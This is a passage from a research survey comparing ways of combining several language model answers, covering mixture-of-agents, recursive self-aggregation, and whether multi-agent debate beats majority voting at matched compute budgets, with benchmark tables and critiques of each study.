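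Choosing the best model for each test requires knowing which one it is. When Li and colleagues pooled the three tests and treated the source of each question as unknown, the coding model was the best single choice. Six samples from it averaged 59.7%. Two of the 13 mixtures did slightly better, and the best reached 60.0%.

To explain these results, they measured the quality and diversity of the proposals in about 70 set-ups per test, varying the models and the sampling temperature. Quality $q$ is the proposers' average accuracy. Diversity $d$ is the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different responses a set contains. They then fitted

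$$t = \alpha q + \beta d + \gamma,$$

where $t$ is the accuracy of the merged answer, and $q$ and $d$ are in standard deviations. On MATH, one standard deviation more quality went with 4.7 points more accuracy, and one more of diversity with 2.8 points. Quality also had the larger coefficient on the other two tests. Both help, but adding a different model often means adding a worse one, and the loss of quality can outweigh the gain in diversity.

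This suggests that mixing should work best with models of about equal ability, but the evidence is inconsistent. On their own, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B both score about 66% on MMLU. Merging three proposals from each gave 70.7%, which is better than merging six from Qwen (69.0%) but worse than merging six from Llama (71.3%). In a sequential version of Self-MoA, which merges a few answers at a time, adding Llama's answers after 30 from Qwen raised accuracy by around 2%. Adding answers from a model about 5% weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5%.

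### Recursive self-aggregation

An aggregator can process only a limited number of solutions at once, so recursive self-aggregation, proposed by Venkatraman and colleagues, repeatedly merges small random groups of them. It needs one model and three settings: the population size $N$, the group size $K$ and the number of steps $T$.

1. Sample $N$ solutions to the problem independently.
2. Form $N$ groups, each containing $K$ different solutions drawn at random from the population.
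3. Give the model the problem and one group at a time, and ask for an improved solution. The $N$ new solutions replace the old population.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the population has gone through $T$ steps, then return one of the final solutions at random.

This can work even when only one of the initial solutions is correct. With $N = 16$ and $K = 4$, each group has a one in four chance of including that solution, so on average four of the 16 groups will. If the model always produced a correct solution from a group that contained one, about four of the next 16 solutions would be correct. Then 73% of new groups would contain at least one correct solution, and about 12 of the following 16 solutions would be correct. A vote over the original 16 would almost certainly have missed the correct answer. However, a wrong solution can spread in the same way if the model favours it.

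Venkatraman and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with $N = 16$, $K = 4$ and $T = 10$. AIME-25 and HMMT-25 each contain 30 competition maths problems, LiveCodeBench contains 1,055 programming problems, and SuperGPQA is a graduate-level multiple-choice test. For self-checking, the model judged 160 of its own solutions, and the score is the average accuracy of those it accepted. All figures are percentages.

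| Method | AIME-25 | HMMT-25 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| Self-checking, 160 answers | 48.2 | 32.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 |
| Vote, 160 answers | 68.3 | 35.0 | – | 48.2 |
| One merge of four answers | 56.5 | 36.2 | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 47.4 |

The lead over voting is large on HMMT-25, at 12.6 points or almost four problems. On AIME-25 it is about one and a half problems, and on SuperGPQA voting was slightly ahead. The comparison matches the number of generated solutions but not the number of input tokens. Each solution can be 8,192 tokens long, so a merging call may have to process more than 32,000 input tokens, while the input for each voting sample is only the problem.

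On the maths tests, the population's coverage, or pass@N, stayed roughly level over the steps, while the accuracy of a randomly chosen member rose towards that level. This suggests that the method mostly spreads correct answers already present at the start and only occasionally creates new ones. On LiveCodeBench, coverage fell by 6 to 8%, so some correct programs were lost.

The model sometimes combines steps from different solutions. In one printed example, the task was to add up the divisors of 9! that end in 1. Only one of the four candidate solutions included the fact that such a divisor can't be even. The merged solution used this fact, factorised 9! with a formula named in only one other candidate, and listed the ten remaining possibilities in a new table. This gave 1, 21 and 81, which add up to the correct answer, 103.

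The method also works with stronger models. On the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8%, again measured on a single attempt, to 59.3%. That was higher than Gemini 3 Deep Think's score, at about a tenth of the cost.

### Does the aggregator read the reasoning?

Wu and colleagues found that a reasoning model can do worse when merging candidate answers than when solving the problem itself, even though it can check each candidate at length before answering. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-4B scored 71.7% on the AIME 2025 problems when it had no candidates to read, 61.7% when it merged eight candidates of which at most three were correct, and 32.9% when all eight were wrong. On GPQA the corresponding scores were 51.5%, 30.8% and 17.2%. Wu and colleagues chose groups with few correct solutions, so ordinary groups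 would lower accuracy less, but a system can't tell in advance which kind of group it has.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether aggregators were just counting answers. They took groups in which four to seven of the eight candidates were correct and swapped the final answers so that most were wrong, leaving the reasoning unchanged. An aggregator that followed the reasoning should have detected the mismatch, but prompted aggregators lost up to 52 points, and aggregators trained by reinforcement learning lost up to 64. Wu and colleagues' own method, which briefly trains a small add-on to the model on the candidates before the model answers, lost 5 to 17 points.

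Other results also suggest that merging often works much like selection. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) chose selection over synthesis partly because Qi and colleagues had found that synthesised answers often copy one of the inputs. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), only about 1% of questions had a correct synthesised answer but no correct candidate. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) offers some evidence to the contrary. Its model, trained to merge the work of several agents, beat a vote over their final answers on eight of nine datasets.

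### Merging long searches and reports

Synthesis has a clearer advantage when the answer is long and no candidate is best in every part. Lee and colleagues studied this with agents that search the web and write up what they find. One run can take up to 100 tool calls, so eight complete runs won't fit in a model's context. Their system, AggAgent, therefore lets the aggregator use tools to look up the final answers, search a run for keywords and read selected steps.

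On BrowseComp, where answers are short, AggAgent scored 71.3% with MiniMax-M2.5, getting one more question right out of 150 than returning the most confident answer did. On HealthBench-Hard, returning the most confident answer scored 8.8, simply merging the eight final answers scored 21.8, and AggAgent scored 24.5. A version of AggAgent that had to pick one run was competitive on some search tasks but much worse on long reports. Part of the gain on reports may come from the grading, since a merged answer can cover more of the listed criteria.

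Combining only the final answers added 3.7% to the cost of the eight runs, and AggAgent added 5.7%. Summarising every run before merging added 41%, and on long reports it did worse than merging the final answers directly, because the summaries lost detail.

A merged answer that includes more correct content can also include more mistakes. *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ Phases A+* (2026) pooled three systems' lists of answers to biomedical questions. The combined list contained more of the correct items than any single system's list, but GPT-5.5 alone scored higher on F1, which also penalises wrong items. Tracking what the candidates agree on can limit this problem. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* compares several long answers to find what they share and where they differ, then uses that comparison to build the final text. This made generated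 biographies more factually precise.

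## Does debate beat independent sampling at the same budget?

Debate usually beats a single answer, but it is much less clear whether it beats self-consistency, a vote over independent answers, at the same budget. Jie Huang and colleagues found that debate had no advantage on grade-school maths when both methods used the same number of generations. In 2024, Smit and colleagues reported that debate often fails to beat self-consistency at matched budgets. Later experiments cover far more models and settings, and their results conflict.

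### Three rounds of debate or nine separate answers

Ferreira and colleagues compared three-agent, three-round debates in the Du format with votes over nine independent answers from the same model. They tested 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Each test had 100 questions, except the last, in which the models wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists. CommonsenseQA has five-option questions about everyday knowledge. The table gives average scores in per cent.

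| Test | Single answer | Vote over nine | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 |
| Biographies | 54.6 | 64.6 | 55.6 | 51.8 |

The arithmetic test was too easy to tell the methods apart. On the next three tests, debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points, but voting gained about as much or more. Across the first four tests, debate and voting differed significantly only on CommonsenseQA, where voting led by 2.3 points. Choi, Zhu and Li's mathematical model of debate predicts roughly a tie, because in that model discussion alone does not, on average, move agents towards or away from the right answer.

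Debate and voting both collect several answers, so some of their gain over a single answer probably comes from having more chances to get one the scoring program can read, rather than from better reasoning. Llama-3.2-3B alone scored 17% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so the program presumably couldn't read many of its answers. Debate raised the score to 49% and voting raised it to 45%.

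The biography result is weak evidence for independent sampling, despite the nine-point gap. Majority voting doesn't work on biographies, so Ferreira and colleagues pooled the claims from all nine biographies and measured what share of the checkable claims were correct. They attribute part of the lead to this pooling, and a user would not receive such a pool.

Debate used 3.4 times as many total tokens as the vote and took 1.6 times as long, so a tie in accuracy favours the vote. Much of the extra computation did not improve accuracy. In a separate test with ten teams of mixed models, a vote over the first answers scored 84.6%, and one exchange raised this to 87.2%. Further rounds left it between 87.0% and 87.5%. The transcripts show that agents did correct one another, switching from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases, but they also switched from right to wrong in 4.0%.

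The three-round format puts debate at a disadvantage because a third of the answers come from a round that adds almost nothing. Comparing a two-round debate with a vote over six answers would be fairer. Ferreira and colleagues used votes over 9, 15 or 21 answers.

### Token limits that distorted the comparison

The initial scores understated debate's performance because some models ran out of room to answer. A model's context window limits the combined length of its prompt and answer. Five of the models wrote very long reasoning and had windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. When the debate transcripts filled these windows, the models returned empty responses, which the scoring program counted as wrong. In seven-agent debates with Qwen3.5-27B, at least 93% of the final-round responses were empty on several tests.

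In the original runs, debate scored 1.84 points below voting. When Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected debates with a 131,000-token window, the gap fell to 0.06 points.

They also found an error that favoured debate. On GPQA Diamond, debate led the vote by 3.2 points across all 23 models, though not significantly. The software had mistakenly limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens per answer instead of 40,960. Independent samples ran out of tokens mid-derivation, whereas debaters in later rounds could build on other agents' answers and finish sooner. With the full limit, debate scored 54.3%, the vote 54.9% and a single answer 49.1%.

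Some errors of this kind may remain in the MMLU-Pro results. The vote averaged 62.8% and debate 60.8%, but some individual scores look odd. Qwen3.5-27B scored 78% alone, 70% with a vote and 53% with debate, and Qwen3.5-9B dropped from 72% alone to 61% with a vote. Voting rarely lowers the accuracy of a usually correct model that much, so missing or cut-off answers are a plausible explanation.

Token limits on each turn can cause similar problems. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) allowed agents 350 tokens per turn on hard arithmetic problems. In pilot runs on difficult MMLU questions, the same limit caused so many formatting failures, especially with a Ministral model, that the MMLU experiment needed a limit of 1,024 tokens.

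### Do mixed models or personas help?

The ReConcile results suggested that debate works best among different models. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with 80 teams of three different models. Each team debated for three rounds, and the control was a vote over nine answers, three from each member. Debate averaged 88.4%, which was 1.04 points lower than the vote's 89.4% (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). On a second set of problems, debate scored 0.93 points lower than the vote.

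Giving more weight to the votes of stronger models widened the vote's lead to 1.35 points. Weights calculated from the first set of problems gave the same lead on the second set.

One exception was teams of three strong models, where debate beat the vote by 0.44 points. In teams with one middling and two weak models, debate did 2.87 points worse. Debate also beat the vote by 2.80 points on MMLU in five-agent teams that used four models, with the weakest included twice. Ferreira and colleagues compared many subgroups, so a few results in debate's favour could be due to chance.

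Mixed teams were still useful. On knowledge questions, debate among weak or middling models beat the best member's single answer by at least ten points in 19 combinations of team and test. The average gain in these cases was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with a vote over the same models. Ferreira and colleagues selected these cases because debate had done well in them, so the vote's larger gain is good evidence that the benefit came from the choice of models rather than their discussion.

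Mixing in weaker models can also make a team worse. Wunderlich and colleagues tested this with Mixture-of-Agents on MMLU-Pro. A two-layer system with three 70-billion-parameter proposers scored 70.1%, while a four-layer system with three 70B and two 8B proposers scored 67.5%.

Personas are a cheaper way to make agents different, since they only require a change to the prompt. Ferreira and colleagues used 50 outlandish ones, including a dread pirate captain and a Zen master who speaks in koans. To measure how much a team's personas differed, they turned each description into a vector using the model's own internal representations. They then put the cosine similarities between the vectors into a matrix $S$ and calculated

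$$D = \det(S).$$

For two personas with similarity $s$, diversity is $1-s^2$, so a similarity of 0.99 gives about 0.02 and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.75. For each model, they ran debates with the three most similar personas, the three most different, and nine sets in between.

Giving the debating agents personas lowered their accuracy, whether the personas were similar or varied. If diversity were what made debate work, similar personas should have made little difference and varied ones should have helped. Compared with debate without personas, the most similar personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA. The most varied personas lowered it by 2.7, 1.3 and 4.4 points, so diversity helped slightly among agents that had personas.

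Ferreira and colleagues suggest that playing a role takes up capacity that small models need for the question. The penalty was smaller for stronger models. With Llama-4-Scout, the largest model they tested, debate with varied personas beat the vote by 87% to 83% on MMLU and by 91% to 89% on CommonsenseQA. These are small differences on 100 questions. The main experiments didn't include ordinary professional personas, which might lower accuracy less than a pirate persona does.

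### Results in favour of multi-agent methods

Wunderlich and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion by trying many versions of each method. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and varied the number of samples, agents, rounds, proposers and layers. The table shows each method's best result using up to about 20 times the estimated computing time of one chain of thought.

| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy |
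|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | – | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Self-refinement did worse than a single chain of thought. In debate, accuracy rose with the number of agents up to four and then fell. Extra rounds did not help, which agrees with Ferreira and colleagues' finding that the first exchange brings nearly all the benefit.

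A search like this compares the methods at their best, but it also favours methods with more settings to try. Self-consistency has only the number of samples to vary, while debate and Mixture-of-Agents each have two settings. The best of many scores on the same questions will also be partly due to luck. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so debate's lead of 1.3 points is weak evidence by itself. Wunderlich and colleagues put more trust in the overall pattern, which held across neighbouring configurations and on a second benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

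They also sorted the questions by difficulty, calling a question easy if the model solved it in more than 75% of 20 attempts and hard if it solved it in fewer than 25%.

| Difficulty | One chain | 1–5 times the computation | 15–20 times the computation | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.4% | 95.6% | 96.6% | 2.2 points |
| Medium | 53.0% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 8.5 points |
| Hard | 8.4% | 13.6% | 17.4% | 9.0 points |

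Extra computation helped most on medium and hard questions, and more than half of those gains came with the first fivefold increase. But these figures are averages over all the methods, including voting, so they can't show that debate has a special advantage on hard questions. Ferreira and colleagues found no such advantage on GPQA Diamond or MMLU-Pro.

Using a larger model was a better use of computation than any of these methods. A single chain of thought from the 70B model scored 64.3%, while every 8B configuration scored below 53%. The largest 8B configurations also needed more computing time than the single 70B run.

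Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, also found that debate beat voting. They compared a vote over 20 answers with five-round debates among four agents, taking the majority answer at round 3. Averaged over eight tests, debate scored 74.8% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 71.6% for the vote. With OLMo-3-7B, debate scored 60.1% and the vote 58.2%.

Most of debate's lead with Qwen comes from 60 questions about morality, on which the vote scored 30% and debate 50%. On the other seven tests, debate's average lead is only 0.8 points. The OLMo results are also uneven. Debate is ten points ahead on accounting and three points behind on the MATH-500 problems. Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiments with several random seeds, but only to compare kinds of debate with one another. They state that their results do not show debate to be generally better than voting.

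### A cultural test without a matched budget

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain. The models read short stories set in 75 countries and answered "yes", "no" or "neither" when asked whether a character's behaviour fitted local etiquette. The prompt included the relevant social rule. Two different models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answered, commented on each other's answers, and then answered again. If they still disagreed, Gemma-2-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, decided.

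Across 21 pairs of models, debate averaged 76.3%, while the same models scored about 67% alone. However, each debate used six calls, or seven if the judge was needed, while the single-model baseline used one. The main comparison did not include a vote over a similar number of independent answers.

The judge, a 27B model, scored 79.2% on its own, which is higher than the average debate. One call to it probably requires less computation than six calls to models of about 8B. Anyone who can run the judge would usually do better to ask it directly.

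Still, the exchange itself seems to have helped. Before the judge stepped in, the debaters' final answers averaged about 71.7%, compared with 68.9% when each model reflected on its own answer instead of reading another model's comments. Both methods took three steps per model. Self-reflection is a weak baseline, though, and a vote might have closed the almost three-point gap.

Debate also made accuracy slightly more even across cultures. With debate, average accuracy for other cultural groups was 96.8% of that for English-speaking countries, compared with 95.5% with a single model.

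### One limit of 960 tokens

Hu and colleagues gave each method a budget of 960 generated tokens per question. They divided the debate's budget among seven calls. Two agents wrote first answers of up to 192 tokens, then rebuttals and closing statements, and a moderator gave the verdict. The test used 300 MuSiQue questions that require combining facts from several passages, and 150 questions from GSM8K.

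| Model and test | Greedy answer | Vote over three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, MuSiQue | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

The GSM8K results are weak evidence about the value of discussion. Llama lost more than 20 points in debate, perhaps because 192 tokens were too few to work through some problems. With Ministral, debate beat the vote by 4.6 points, but the vote scored 16 points below a single greedy answer. Hu and colleagues think the sampling temperature was probably unsuitable for arithmetic with that model.

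Debate beat the vote overall only with Llama on MuSiQue, where it got ten more answers right. It gained 14 correct answers on the 74 questions where the three answers in the vote all differed, and lost four on the other 226. There is no majority when all three answers differ, so a few more samples might have helped on those 74 questions.

Each call included about 2,000 tokens of source passages, so the seven-call debate used about 14,000 tokens on passages and the vote used 6,000. With the same total tokens as the debate, a vote could have included about seven answers.

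Running a debate only when all three votes differed beat the best fixed method by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, though both gains were within the noise. With Llama, this rule missed 31 of the 47 questions on which debate corrected the vote, because at least two of the three votes had agreed. Hu and colleagues also asked Llama to give a reason why its unanimous answer might be wrong and then decide whether to keep it. It changed its answer all 127 times, including the 66 times it had been right.

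### Equal thinking tokens and the data-processing argument

Tran and Kiela limited thinking tokens instead, and divided the limit among the agents in a team. In their debates, two agents answered, each criticised and improved on the other's answer, and a judge chose between the results. They also tested a team whose members answered independently before a judge picked one answer. The table gives the average percentage accuracy across four models and two sets of multi-hop questions.

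| Limit on thinking tokens | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Independent answers with a judge | 28.0 | 31.0 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 41.1 | 42.0 |

Excluding the 100-token limit, which Tran and Kiela discount, one agent with the whole token budget did slightly better than debate on average. Debate beat the independent team at limits below 10,000 tokens and tied with it at 10,000. This favours debate, but the independent team used a judge instead of a majority vote, so the comparison differs from the one Ferreira and colleagues made.

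Few systems used their full thinking-token limit. With a limit of 10,000 on the MuSiQue questions, Qwen3-30B used 1,462 tokens alone, 4,465 in debate and 6,230 in the independent team. It was most accurate alone, at 27.1%, compared with 24.4% in debate and 24.5% in the independent team. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in debate than alone at a limit of 5,000, scoring 47.0% compared with 41.9%. But its score alone rose to 45.5% when the prompt asked it to consider several interpretations before answering, which closed most of the gap.

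Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context available to a single agent, and $M$ the messages that a team produces from that context. Because $M$ comes from $C$, it can't contain information about the answer that $C$ lacks. The data-processing inequality expresses this as

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M),$$

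where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a document shows which of four equally likely cities is the answer, and an agent's summary of it rules out only two. A perfect reader of the document will always be right, while a perfect reader of the summary will be right half the time.

The same reasoning applies to error rates. Someone who has $C$ could write the messages $M$ themselves and then use whatever method the reader of $M$ would have used. So if $P_e$ is the lowest error rate that any possible reader could achieve,

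$$P_e(C) \leq P_e(M).$$

The proof is correct, but it concerns the best possible reader, and real models are far from that. Suppose a model must find the larger prime factor of 8,051. The number determines the answer, so a message that says "8,051 = 83 × 97" adds no information in this sense, but it would still greatly help a model that had failed to find the factors. The inequality also applies to a model's own chain of thought, since the model generates that from its context too. If the inequality determined how well real models perform, chain of thought could never help either.

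The inequality also compares a reader who has the full context with one who has only the messages. In the Du protocol, every agent sees the original question and the other agents' answers, so the messages add to its context. When the agents are different models, one may also know a fact that another lacks. The ideal reader in the proof could work out what the other model would write, but a real model can't.

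Tran and Kiela acknowledge assuming that a single agent uses its context perfectly, and they tested what happens when it can't. They corrupted Qwen3-30B's thinking text before it gave an answer, and compared a single agent with a team that solved the question one step at a time. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent led 24.3% to 21.7%, but when they replaced 70%, the team led 22.5% to 20.0%. Hiding 70% of the text also put the team ahead, but deleting 70% of it or adding irrelevant sentences did not. These results suggest that a team can do better when a single agent's reasoning is badly damaged, but the tests didn't measure how often ordinary reasoning is that bad, and the team did not use debate.

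### Why the studies disagree

The table shows debate's score minus the score for independent sampling, in percentage points. For Tran and Kiela, independent sampling means the team with a judge.

| Study | Models | Matched resource | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues, identical agents | 23 open models | Number of answers | −0.4 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, mixed teams | 80 teams | Number of answers | −1.0 |
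| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B | Number of answers | +3.2, +1.9 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Estimated computing time | +1.3 |
| Hu and colleagues | Two 8B models | Limit on generated tokens | −22.6 to +4.6 |
| Tran and Kiela | Four reasoning models | Limit on thinking tokens | 0.0 to +9.0 |

Studies disagree partly because they measure budgets in different resources. Wunderlich and colleagues estimate computing time, and with their formulas and hardware figures, reading a token takes about a twelfth as long as writing one. This is because a processor can handle all the tokens in a prompt together but has to load the model's weights again for each token it writes. Debate involves a lot of reading, so it appears much less demanding on this measure than in a count of total tokens. A larger budget still might not have helped self-consistency in their experiment,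 since its accuracy had levelled off at around ten samples.

Ferreira and colleagues' main comparison probably underestimates debate a little, because it fixed the debate at three rounds, one more than it needed. Wunderlich and colleagues searched for the best number of agents and rounds, so their results probably overestimate debate.

Whether debate beats voting can depend on the task, even for one model. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B did better with debate than with voting on MuSiQue but far worse on GSM8K. Small tests make such differences harder to interpret. In Zhao and colleagues' Qwen results, a 12-question difference on one subject accounted for 2.5 points of the 3.2-point average lead, because the average weighted every test equally.

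Differences between models are harder to explain. On MMLU-Pro, debate beat voting with Llama 3.1 70B but lost on average across Ferreira and colleagues' mostly smaller models. Their strong mixed teams gained slightly from debate, while weaker teams did worse. Stronger models may be better at judging one another's reasoning, but size alone can't explain the results, because Zhao and colleagues found debate ahead with models of only 4 and 7 billion parameters.

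## Why does discussion often add so little, and what changes that?

Agents in a debate correct one another, yet the vote they take afterwards is often no more accurate than a vote over their first answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proposed an explanation and reported the results that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi later reanalyzed. They had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven tests, then compared a vote over the first answers with votes after two, three or five rounds of discussion. Depending on the setup, agents read everyone's answers, read only some, or left a central agent to combine them in each round. The table gives average accuracy over the seven tests, in per cent.

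| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote over five first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Everyone reads everyone, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Everyone reads everyone, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Agents read some of the others, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

The vote also used only five model calls, compared with 15 for two rounds of discussion. But the averages overstate how general its lead in accuracy was. Qwen's gap comes from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of full discussion scored 76%. On the other six tests, the vote averaged 73.2% and discussion 73.4%. With Llama, the vote still led by 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded.

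The method used to extract final answers can change whether voting or debate scores higher. On the GSM8K maths problems, Qwen scored 94.0% with a vote and 88.7% with debate when every agent had to end with its answer in a fixed format. With the extraction rules from Du and colleagues' original experiments, the vote scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from agents restating their answers in a form that the program could read.

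### Agents that only count answers

To explain why discussion adds so little, Choi and colleagues modelled an agent as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with probability proportional to its weight. When it reads its peers' answers, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for each peer that gave that answer.

Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It then reads one answer from a peer with the same belief. With probability 0.6 the peer is right, and the agent's belief rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 the peer is wrong, and the belief falls to 3/6. On average, the new belief is

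$$0.6\times\frac{4}{6}+0.4\times\frac{3}{6}=0.6,$$

which is where it started. The same thing happens with any weights and any number of peers. If the weights add up to $S$ and the belief is $p$, the right answer has weight $pS$. Of $m$ answers from peers with the same belief, $pm$ will be right on average, so the expected new belief is

$$\frac{pS+pm}{S+m}=p.$$

A sequence like this, whose expected next value always equals its current value, is called a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example. Individual debates may move towards or away from the right answer, but more rounds don't change the average.

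This result is about one agent's belief, whereas a debate returns a vote. In this model, discussion makes the vote slightly worse. Suppose three agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one. A vote over their first answers is right 64.8% of the time. If each agent then counts all three answers, including its own, its belief in the right answer becomes 0.75 when all three were right, 0.625 when two were, 0.5 when one was and 0.375 when none were. Averaged over these cases, a new vote is right 64.2% of the time. The agents are as accurate as before, but their errors are more alike, so voting removes fewer of them.

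The proof assumes that each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. This holds if all the agents start with the same weights and read everyone's answers. It can fail if the agents are arranged in a ring and read only their neighbours' answers, because their beliefs drift apart. Even then, Choi and colleagues found that accuracy stayed roughly level in practice.

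The more important assumption is that agents only count answers, so a careful derivation and a wild guess both add 1. If agents could recognise better arguments, so that a right answer added 2 and a wrong one still added 1, the expected belief in the example would rise to $0.6\times\frac{5}{7}+0.4\times\frac{3}{6}\approx 0.63$. If wrong answers were more persuasive and added 2 while right ones added 1, it would fall to about 0.57. Counting also doesn't account for Du and colleagues' arithmetic example, where two agents with different wrong answers worked out the right one together. The theorem therefore implies that discussion can help only if agents do more than count.

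Real agents came close to this model on several tests. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the average Qwen agent scored 79.0% after one round of discussion and 78.7% after five. But on formal logic, average accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The arithmetic results fit the model even less well. Qwen's single answers were 81.4% accurate, but the average agent scored only 54.0% in the first round of discussion. A fair game wouldn't produce a loss that large, so reading other answers seems to have misled the agents.

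Choi and colleagues then tried to bias debate toward correct answers. When they stopped agents from changing correct answers, Qwen's average after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. That requires an answer key, so they also tested two rules that use the majority answer instead. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the last round's majority, and in the other, it adopts the majority answer with a probability of 30%. These rules raised debate to 76.3% at best, just below the 76.9% from voting without discussion.

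### Right answers abandoned

Wynn and colleagues also compared votes before and after debate, using ten teams of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Debate lowered the accuracy of all ten teams on CommonsenseQA, by between 0.8 and 8.0 points, of seven teams on MMLU and of four on GSM8K. The largest drop was on MMLU, where a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. Having a majority of strong agents only partly protected a team, as two GPT-4o-mini agents with one Mistral agent still lost up to 2.2 points on each test. Wynn and colleagues report that agents often gave up right answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and tended to agree with flawed arguments instead of challenging them.

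An agent might also change a right answer because the prompt asks it to try again. *The Cost of Consensus* separates these two effects. Teams of ten identical agents answered a question, revised their answers twice and then voted. In the debate condition, each agent read the other nine agents' answers. In the self-correction condition, each agent got the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems. GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, and MMLU-Hard covers five difficult subjects. The table gives percentage accuracy and total tokens per question.

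| Model and test | One answer | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning | Debate tokens | Self-correction tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
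| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |

Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six rows, although the differences for Llama are within the noise. Both methods generated the same number of answers, but debate used two to three times as many tokens because the agents read one another's answers, and this did not raise its scores above self-correction's. The size of self-correction's lead is less certain, because Qwen's six-point gap on MMLU-Hard disappeared at a higher sampling temperature, where debate scored 61.7% and self-correction 60.0%.

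The large gains over a single answer on GSM-Hard are partly due to the prompt, which limited the first answer to four lines. A single Qwen agent with room to work carefully and check itself scored 43.5% on GSM-Hard. On MMLU-Hard, it scored 66.7%, the same as ten self-correcting agents, and used only 619 tokens.

The clearest case of agents abandoning right answers in debate is Ministral on GSM-Hard. In the last round, its agents gave up 70.0% of the right answers they held and corrected only 10.7% of the wrong ones. Debate failed on 100 attempts where self-correction succeeded. In 96 of these, at least one debater had started with the right answer, and in 56 most debaters had.

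Elsewhere the gains and losses nearly cancelled. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen agents corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and abandoned 12.9% of their right ones, but these percentages apply to different numbers of answers. If 60 out of 100 answers are right, the agents lose about eight of them and fix about eight of the other 40, so accuracy stays about the same. *The Cost of Consensus* instead describes this as a constructive exchange whose benefit was lost in the final vote. On average, 90.1% of debating agents gave their team's most common answer, compared with 81.7% after self-correction. Anyone who took agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore have trusted the debating team more, even though it was less accurate.

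### Much disagreement and few changed answers

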